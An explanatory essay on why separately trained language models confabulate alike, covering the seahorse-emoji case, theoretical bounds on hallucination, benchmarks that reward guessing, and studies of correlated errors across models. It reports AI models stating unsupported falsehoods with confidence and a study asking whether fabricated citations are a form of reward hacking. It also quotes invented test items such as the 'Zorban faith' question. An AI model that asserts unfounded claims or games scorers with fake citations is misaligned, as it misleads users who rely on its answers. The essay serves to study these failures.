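# Why different language models make the same unfounded claims, and how to tell pattern from knowledge

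## What it means for models to confabulate alike

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state as fact things that nothing in their training supports. Models from different companies often give the same false answer to the same question, even though the companies train them separately. A person who checks one assistant against another can then mistake the shared error for confirmation.

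The seahorse emoji is a small, well-documented case. Emoji are characters in Unicode, the standard that lets computers exchange text, and no version of Unicode has ever contained a seahorse. Neither did the early Japanese phone sets, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), and Unicode declined a proposal for one in 2018. The "was real" in that title refers to a seahorse that Matt Sephton, writing as gingerbeardman (2026), found among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Toshiba word processor and described in *Long time no sea*. Hardly anyone can be remembering that one, yet many people remember a small seahorse emoji with a curled tail, usually facing left. The petition *Reinstate the Seahorse Emoji to Our Keyboards* states, "There used to be a seahorse emoji and now it's gone". A shared false memory like this is usually called the Mandela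 effect.

Language models gave the same answer when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first known screenshots to October 2024 and the peak of public attention to autumn 2025. In *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 told Tangermann that the emoji existed, printed a unicorn and then a wave, apologised, and still maintained that the seahorse was "definitely" in the standard set. OpenAI's GPT-5 printed dozens of wrong symbols for one user.

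The agreement was wide but not universal. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, and Tangermann got a correct answer from Google's AI Mode. Some of these answers probably came from web pages that the assistants looked up on the spot, since AI Mode is a search product and heise noticed that Gemini and Meta AI also referred to a blog post about the phenomenon.

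In Opper's poll *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, six of eight OpenAI models voted yes. Three of the six gave a Unicode code point, the number that identifies a character, but U+1F9F8 is the teddy bear, U+1F99C is the parrot and U+1F99F is the mosquito. In a second Opper poll with the same title, newer models from six companies all ended up voting no, although Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had first answered yes. By then the joke was widespread online, so the newer models may have learned the right answer from people laughing at the older ones.

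Most later accounts draw on a 2025 post by the AI researcher Theia Vogel, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* She offered two explanations, which duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes. One is that many people in the training text believe the emoji exists. The other is that the belief is "convergent", meaning that a person or a model could reasonably assume Unicode includes a seahorse because it includes so many other aquatic animals.

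Copying and inference are hard to tell apart from a model's output. In Opper's first poll, GPT-3.5 Turbo described the seahorse emoji as facing left with a curly tail, exactly as people remember it. The match suggests copying, but someone who had never seen the Reddit threads could give the same description, because seahorses have curly tails and most animal emoji drawn in profile face left. A Reddit post listed by Know Your Meme is slight evidence for inference, though it is only one screenshot of one model. The poster asked ChatGPT for a dragonfly emoji, which does not exist either, and got a similarly tangled answer, even though no comparable group of people seems to remember one.

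### How a model learns and how it answers

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers filter the text beforehand, but the procedure doesn't measure whether the text is true, so it trains the model to predict a thread full of confident false memories in the same way as Unicode's own character list.

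Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, have people or other models pick the better of two replies, and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This training teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing it, and shapes its tone and how readily it admits ignorance. One theory is that models guess because confident answers score higher than "I don't know".

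When a user asks something, the finished model writes its reply one token at a time. Sloan's *Winter Garden* presents this process as a short loop of ordinary code. The loop runs the text so far through the model, gets the probabilities for the next token, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a stop signal or a length limit. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Each token also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a reply that opens with "Yes" will tend to continue the way other replies that open with "Yes" do.

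Vogel looked inside the model during one such step. A model is a stack of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. A final calculation compares the last list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and the best matches get the highest probabilities. The logit lens, which *interpreting GPT* describes for OpenAI's early model GPT-2, applies this calculation to lists from the middle of the stack to show how the answer changes from layer to layer.

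According to *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), Vogel found that the late layers build up something like "seahorse + emoji". The same combination with "fish" has a matching emoji, but the one with "seahorse" does not. The final step has to return something, so it returns a near neighbour. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's similar explanation that the sampler picks "the closest token – a fish emoji". The fish is now part of the text and plainly does not fit the sentence before it, so the most likely continuation is a correction and another attempt, which fails in the same way.

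In Opper's first poll, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo asserted that the emoji exists without trying to print it. That is a false statement about Unicode, and a model can make it without any gap in its vocabulary. Spicker concludes that this is no ordinary hallucination, since the model's picture of the world is correct and only its vocabulary has a gap, but that doesn't account for these answers. Vogel's layer findings explain why a model produces fish and unicorns when it does try to print the emoji, but not why it says the emoji exists. A model can presumably combine "emoji" with any noun, so the combination is no evidence that the model ever encountered such an emoji.

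### Confabulation, hallucination and invention on request

A confabulation is a claim that a model states as fact without information to support it. Much of the literature calls this "hallucination". Writers who prefer "confabulation" point to the medical meanings of the two words. A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, whereas a confabulating patient fills a gap in memory with plausible material, without intending to deceive. A model answering a question about Unicode from its training perceives nothing, so confabulation is the closer comparison, though neither is exact.

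Another, practical reason is that "hallucination" now covers many kinds of failure. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish ten subtypes, including drifting off topic and missing a format the user required, neither of which has to involve a claim about the world.

Confabulation is defined by a lack of support, so a confabulated claim can happen to be true. A model that guesses someone's birthday and presents the guess as fact has confabulated even if the date is right.

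Confabulation also excludes invention that the user asked for. Willison (2025) gave a small model the prompt "Tell me about dogs", and it replied in the voice of a veterinary doctor who claimed to have worked with over 1,000 dogs. Neither the doctor nor the dogs existed, so this was a confabulation. If the prompt had asked for a monologue by a fictional vet, the same words would have been a fair response. Cases in between are harder to judge. A request for a lively biography of a real person, for example, invites a lively style but not made-up employers.

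Tang and colleagues tested whether more inventive models are also less reliable, as people sometimes argue. They scored the same replies once for imagination, meaning novelty that the prompt allowed, and once for hallucination, meaning unsupported invention. For example, a workable repair improvised from the tools listed in a prompt counts as imagination, and a call to a software function that does not exist counts as hallucination. They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and made 189 comparisons, pairing each kind of imagination with each kind of hallucination. Twenty-three held up under their statistical checks, and in 22 of those the models that did better on imagination hallucinated less.

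They conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination, but a correlation across models can't establish that. General ability might raise imagination scores and lower hallucination scores, and they adjusted for ability using only a rough proxy. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model can't be creative without confabulating.

### Pattern, knowledge and memorisation

A pattern is what is typical of a kind of thing, and a model can use it to produce a plausible answer about any member of that kind. For instance, familiar sea animals tend to have emoji, as the dolphin, whale, octopus, crab and squid do. A model can rely on that pattern alone to answer correctly that there is an octopus emoji. It can also use the pattern to answer that there is a seahorse emoji, although none exists.

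Here, knowledge means a true answer based on information about the particular thing asked, so that the answer would be different if the fact and its record were different. For example, Unicode turned down a seahorse emoji in 2018. A model couldn't work out that year or outcome from general information about sea animals, so one that reliably gives both has almost certainly learned them from text about the decision. If Unicode had accepted the emoji, that text would be different, and so would the model's answer.

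A correct answer about the octopus emoji can be weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that relied on the pattern would have said yes even if Unicode had left the octopus out. Even a correct "no" about the seahorse is weaker evidence than it seems, since people seldom ask whether an emoji exists unless there is some doubt, and a model could learn that regularity too.

Memorisation is the reproduction of something specific from the training data, such as a sentence, a date or a picture. It is easy to mistake for knowledge because a memorised answer does concern the particular thing, but the item may already be wrong in the training data. Heise mentions another Mandela effect, "Luke, I am your father", a famous misquotation that Darth Vader never speaks. A model that repeated it word for word would reproduce its training text faithfully and answer falsely. Similarly, a model that had memorised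 the whole seahorse petition would have text about the emoji but no information about whether it existed, because the petition's author was relying on a memory that did not depend on anything in Unicode.

A model can also give a wrong answer because it relies on an accurate memory. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested thirty-six models on doctored versions of famous images, some of which had a person erased. When the model Kimi-K3 named the missing person, it detected the forgery 22.0% of the time. When it answered that the person could not be identified, it detected the forgery 43.9% of the time. In the first case, it apparently remembered the original correctly and described that instead of the picture it was given. Only eleven of the thirty-six models showed this difference, so it is not a general rule.

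### One model repeating itself, several models agreeing

An assistant draws its tokens at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Self-consistency is the share of a model's repeated answers that match its most common one. A model that answers "yes" 99 times out of 100 has a self-consistency of 99%. All hundred answers come from the same weights, so the figure measures how firmly training settled the model on "yes" and is not direct evidence of whether the emoji exists.

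Cross-model agreement is the share of different models that give the same answer. It seems to be better evidence than one model repeating its answer, but the models have to be separate. Opper's first panel came entirely from OpenAI, and successive models from one company probably share much of their data and methods. Consistent confabulation is the same or nearly the same confabulation from several separately trained models. Showing it requires a case like GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 all saying that a seahorse emoji exists.

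When two models give the same wrong answer, the match is more striking if there were many possible wrong answers. "Is there a seahorse emoji?" has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong will agree. But a model that also gives a code point has more than a million in Unicode to choose from. OpenAI's three models each gave a different one. GPT-5.1 gave U+1F99C, and Kimi K2.5 seems to have given the same one, judging from another model's rebuttal in Opper's second poll. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 also both dated the emoji to 2018.

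That is much too close to be chance, but the two models need not have copied from anywhere. Unicode gave a batch of new animals from 2018 a short run of numbers, with the lobster at U+1F99E, between the parrot and the mosquito. Models that placed the seahorse among the animals most likely to be near it would choose numbers within a few places of each other. The date may also have come from garbled text about the seahorse proposal, which Unicode declined that year.

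Several causes could bring separately trained models to the same confabulation:

- They may have learned it from the same web text, where people had already written it.
- Their developers may have used the same fine-tuning data, the example answers and comparisons of post-training.
- One model may have learned it from another's output, either because a developer trained on that output deliberately or because it had spread across the web.
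- Each model may have drawn the same inference from the same evidence, in which case nobody need ever have written the claim down.

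## Why a model answers when it does not know

Two models can give the same unfounded answer only if both answer, and either could decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and telling it to respond only if it knew. It responded every time, with 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

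"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pre-training produces a model that makes some false statements even if every sentence it learned from was true. It also argues that developers then judge the finished assistant with tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

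### Judging text and producing it

A model trained only on true text could avoid falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting its training documents word for word. But either model would be bad at predicting new text, which is what pre-training optimises for. The paper therefore has to show that a model that predicts text well will make errors, and it does so by comparing the model's job with an easier one.

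The easier job is to judge whether a statement is valid. Imagine a long list of plausible statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. A judge has to mark each one as valid or as an error. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It marks a statement as valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

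err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model's output is false, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of statements on the list that the same model misjudges. |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training source.

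The factor of two comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts a false statement. The false statements share half the list equally, so this one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the list. To be accepted, it must have a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the list. Now suppose the judge rejects true statements that make up 5% of the list, and therefore 10% of the training source. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its output below the threshold. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements can account for very little of that 10%, and nearly all of it goes to false ones.

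Pre-training tends to keep δ small. When δ is large, scaling the probabilities of all the above-threshold statements up or down together would improve the model's predictions. Pre-training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve prediction, so it will probably have already made such a simple change.

Suppose the model has to name the birthday of someone whose birthday the training text never mentions. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no evidence favoring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge it rejects every date. It therefore wrongly rejects the true dates, which make up half the list. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. Counting directly gives 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

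The inequality is useful beyond obvious cases, such as the fact that a random date is usually wrong, because it holds for any model and any kind of statement. It therefore links a model's errors to how learnable the subject is. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. The bound then falls to zero, which is consistent with how rarely models misspell words.

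### Facts that appear only once

Estimating how often a model will get a class of facts wrong requires knowing how many of those facts its training text leaves out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample, is roughly the probability that the next fact from the same source will be new. If 1,000 mentions of birthdays include 200 people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will concern somebody new. The model has no information about those people, so a calibrated model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

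The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many other facts are missing from the training data. A model may well have memorised the once-seen facts, and the estimate does not imply that it gets them wrong.

The 2025 version adds questions and the option of saying "I don't know". That option doesn't rescue a calibrated model. If the training source usually answers birthday questions with a date, the model will usually give a date too, including for people it has never encountered. With at least 99% probability,

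err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the once-seen share, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. With sr at 20%, a billion examples and δ at zero, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each and leave 19%. With only a million examples they take off more than 12 points and leave less than 8%. The popular short form, "20% seen once means at least 20% wrong", is therefore safe only for very large collections.

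Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The rate of false output rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in training. They also deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the false output. Both results fit the theory, in which a model can go below the bound only by becoming less calibrated.

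The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, that each fact has one wording, and that users' questions resemble the training text. Kalai and colleagues reply that more realistic conditions would mostly lead to more errors. That is convincing for errors in the text, but less so for independence, because real facts are rarely so arbitrary. For instance, a first name often narrows down a birth year, and a model that uses such a pattern will make fewer errors than the bound predicts.

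Models are notorious for inventing book and article references. Yet authors publicise their work, so most references appear many times and the share seen only once should be low. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is consistent with a lower bound, but it means that once-seen facts account for only part of the problem.

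A bigger limitation is that pre-trained models are calibrated but finished assistants often are not. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. An assistant can therefore avoid these errors by abstaining, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable. The second half of the theory then has to explain why assistants still guess.

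### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

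If a wrong answer loses L points, the average score for answering becomes p − (1 − p)L. This is higher than the zero that abstaining still earns only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Guessing pays above | Birthday guess (1 in 365) | Answer with a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | +0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −2.00 |

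Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors under the grading instructions.

Scoring models only on accuracy can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. When the researchers added a one-sentence instruction telling both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, narrowly ahead of o4-mini, but its error rate rose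 to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, so GPT-5-mini had evidently been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong.

Leaderboards influence a model's weights through its developers, who choose the data and training methods that score well. The influence is more direct when developers use a benchmark's questions for reinforcement learning. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any response without the correct number earns zero. Human raters can have the same effect, since they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

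The argument that these rewards cause confabulation is stronger than the evidence for it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in post-trained models but did not raise it in the base models. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the works existed, scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

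These results are consistent with training rewarding answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that tries to supply citations on request will invent some when it runs out of real ones. To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrications change with it.

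Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors in the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question. They concede that ordinary users rarely state one. Stating the penalty is also not enough on its own. When they told four leading models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for an error, all four scored below zero, so the models would have done better by never answering.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a collapse that can follow training with penalties. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question. If every attempt is "I don't know", they all earn the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

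### How often current models guess

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran the same four models on SimpleQA with no mention of scoring. They then added a check in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
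|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The self-consistency check removed about two thirds of the errors from the first three models, but it also removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. It helped Claude Opus 4.5 least. That model already declined a third of the questions, and the check couldn't catch most of its remaining errors because the model made them the same way twice.

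Newer models do better, though they differ widely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025 the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the benchmarking firm that runs the test.

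By December 2026 the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 67, even though the firm had since removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 earned that score at its "Max" setting, with 79% of answers correct. About 12% must then have been wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9% or so. So wrong answers made up more than half of the cases where it didn't answer correctly. For two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon (Medium) and Argon (High), that share was 4%.

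A model can have a low figure without knowing much. The next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. OpenAI gives the related example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can say so, but one that knows a little has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Still, the gap between 4% and more than half, among leading models in the same month, is strong evidence that frequent guessing results from how developers train a model and is not a fixed property of the technology.

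### Wrong answers about familiar facts

An incorrect answer need not come from random guessing, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, though the account so far treats it as a guess made without information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also give wrong answers about facts that they can state correctly when asked directly.

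They used Wikipedia to find pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. In their illustrative example, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the person did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but Einstein appears so often in text about special relativity that a model may choose him anyway. They put 2,925 such questions to models from four companies, without web access and at two levels of reasoning effort. They also tested the decisive fact with two separate probe questions, one for each scientist.

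Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%. Depending on the model and setting, between 36% and 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. It had missed both in at most 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

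This is good evidence that ignorance alone doesn't explain the errors, though the share of facts counted as "known" is probably too high. A model can answer a probe correctly from a pattern, without any information about that scientist. The questions also forced a choice between two names, so they can't show whether the models would have abstained. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the other models'.

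Hu and colleagues argue that models err when an association common in the training text overrides the detail that should decide the question. In its simplest form, their mathematical version assumes that the wording of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The most obvious prediction of their explanation is that models favor the more famous scientist, but every model erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at high effort, for example, erred on 8.2% of those questions and on 13.5% of the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that narrower associations cause the errors, such as the one between a person and a particular award, but they couldn't measure these because they had no access to the training data.

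A second set of 500 everyday questions needed no outside facts. It grew out of puzzles like whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where many models recommend walking even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The models gave the answer that usually goes with that kind of question, even though the deciding information was in the prompt.

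### From guessing to guessing alike

None of this explains why two models would make the same guess. The inequality sets a minimum for the total probability that a model puts on false answers, but it doesn't determine how that probability is divided among them. Scoring rules reward guessing without favouring any particular wrong answer. If the guesses were as arbitrary as the facts, two models would seldom make the same one.

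In examples from Kalai and colleagues, different models gave different answers. They asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. When they later asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". But GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 seem to have given the same code point for the seahorse emoji, out of more than a million, although they had no more to go on.

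## How often different models give the same wrong answer

When two models both get a question wrong, the chance that they give the same wrong answer depends on how each one divides its errors among the wrong answers. Let p_a be the share of the first model's errors that go to wrong answer a, and q_a the second model's share. Then

P(same answer, given that both are wrong) = Σ_a p_a × q_a

where the sum runs over every wrong answer. Two models answering in separate sessions can't influence each other, so this holds exactly for any single question. They coincide often only if both lean towards the same answers.

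Suppose two models are both wrong about a birthday, and each spreads its errors evenly over the 364 wrong dates. The chance that both give any particular wrong date is (1/364)², so the chance that they match is 1/364, or about 0.3%. Now suppose that one wrong answer accounts for 60% of each model's errors. The chance that both give that answer is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The remaining 40% adds almost nothing if the models scatter it thinly, and 16 percentage points if both put all of it on one other answer. So a shared preference of only 60% makes a match more than a hundred times as likely as an even spread does.

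Researchers have to calculate the sum for each question and then average the results. If they pooled the answers from a whole test first, the wrong answers might look evenly spread over A, B, C and D even if all the models that got a given question wrong had picked the same option.

Comparisons between models also have to distinguish giving the same wrong answer from being wrong on the same questions, which happens whenever some questions are harder than others. *HalluScore* (2026) reports a 65.8% overlap between the questions on which two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, confabulated. For GPT-5 and most other models, the overlap was often below 35%. Neither figure shows whether the answers matched, and GPT-5's overlap is low partly because it made fewer errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates the two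 by multiplying the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is by the chance that their answers match when both are wrong. The coincidence formula gives only the chance of a match.

### Questions about invented concepts

No model can have information about a concept that someone has just made up, so questions about invented concepts are a good test of shared guessing. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had 13 models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects. For each subject, each model wrote 20 "direct" questions without preparation and 20 "context" questions, each based on a textbook paragraph it had first written about an invented concept. That made 8,840 questions, each with four options, one of them marked as correct by the model that wrote the question.

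All 13 models then answered the questions in fresh sessions, with the options shuffled and without the paragraphs. One direct question was which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the sacred texts of the "Zorban faith", with options including an eclipse of twin moons and the rising of a blue comet. An option counts as correct only because the question's writer marked it, and random guessing would match the writer's choice 25% of the time. The models matched it 54% of the time on direct questions and 86% on context questions, and some pairs reached 96%. Both averages are the same in the journal version, *Shared Imagination* (2025).

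The rates count only questions that a model answered. On average, the models answered 89% of the direct questions and 98% of the context questions, though Claude 3 Opus declined more than half of the direct ones. The averages include models answering their own questions, but those are only 13 of the 169 pairings. Models tended to do best on direct questions written by models from their own family, while a few strong models did best on context questions almost regardless of which model had written them.

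Zhou and colleagues looked for simple explanations. In the context questions of most writers, the marked option was the longest of the four more than half the time. That is a clue, but always picking the longest option would still fall well short of 86%, and length was almost no help in the direct questions. The researchers also tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. They used four open models to score each option as an answer to the question, without including the other three options, and picked the one with the lowest perplexity. They also guessed the answers to 340 of the questions themselves.

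| How the option was chosen | Direct questions | Context questions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models | 54% | 86% |
| Human guessers | 35% | 55% |
| Lowest perplexity (four models) | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| Five older models | 23–27% | 24–30% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

The order of the options can't explain the main result, because the researchers shuffled them. Restoring the writer's original order usually raised agreement a little, but by up to about 10 points when a model answered its own direct questions.

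The researchers who guessed at the answers beat chance by using the kind of clue that helps students in badly written exams. One question asked what reduces the strength of correlations in entangled quantum systems, and the options included both "quantum entanglement dampening" and "quantum entanglement creation". The models evidently used such clues better than the researchers did.

The writer chooses a correct answer and builds three wrong ones around it, so the 86% measures how well another model can identify the option the writer intended, not how often two models would independently invent the same fact.

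The journal version comes closer to measuring that. Four GPT models answered the questions without seeing any options, and GPT-4o graded their answers from 0 to 100. An answer equivalent to the marked option earned 100, one equivalent to a wrong option earned 50, and one unlike any of the four options earned close to 0. The averages were 40 for direct questions and 61 for context questions. Near misses and wrong options also earned points, so these averages aren't the percentage of answers that matched the marked option. Still, models that invented answers freely should have scored much lower. Asking the same four models to reason before choosing an option made little difference. They chose the marked option on 53% of direct questions and 86% of context questions.

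When the researchers added a fifth option stating that the concept did not exist, the models chose it for 59% of the direct questions, ranging from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 90% for GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the agreement on direct questions therefore depended on the lack of such an option. On context questions, however, the models chose the fifth option only 28% of the time.

The models did better when asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, and recognised 55% of the paragraphs as invented. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models often recognise fiction but don't use that knowledge when answering a question. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models saw the whole paragraph in one test and only the question in the other.

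The five older models, from BERT and GPT-2 up to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, performed at about chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the assistants their developers made from them, so the effect doesn't require post-training. The older models may have scored at chance only because they couldn't handle the multiple-choice format, since models of that generation also did poorly on ordinary multiple-choice exams. All 13 main models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates could be quite different for current models, some of which decline to answer far more readily.

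### Ordinary test questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, with real questions from existing exams and models' recorded answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it counted how often they gave the same answer when both were wrong.

On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options, and the average was 60%, compared with one third by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than they would by chance.

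By the coincidence formula, two models would match 42% of the time if both spread their errors evenly over the same 2.4 wrong options, though most of the questions offer nine. A match rate of 60% corresponds to about 1.7 wrong options out of three.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which shared traits go with agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. But typical pairs with different developers and architectures still matched about 40% of the time, so these shared traits explain only a small part of the agreement. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a similar effect of model family when 15 open models judged true-or-false claims, where only one wrong verdict is possible. They read the verdicts from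 the models' internal activity, and the error correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them.

On HELM, two models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect: two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often, raising the rate from 60% to about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points.

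On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were each wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those (99.87%). Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Separately trained models are unlikely to match that closely, so the two may share an underlying model, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under both names. In either case, models listed under different names and companies aren't necessarily separate.

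In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, instead of choosing from a set of options. The researchers treated the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error, and these errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. More accurate models again had more similar errors. But for each pair of models, the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so if the human was unusually harsh about a résumé, both models would seem to err in the same direction.

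This problem is more serious in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The paper defines each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so all three models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who ignored the questions and each picked a random number between 40% and 60% for each one would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99. The reported correlations are therefore very weak evidence that the three models' forecasts are related, although they may be.

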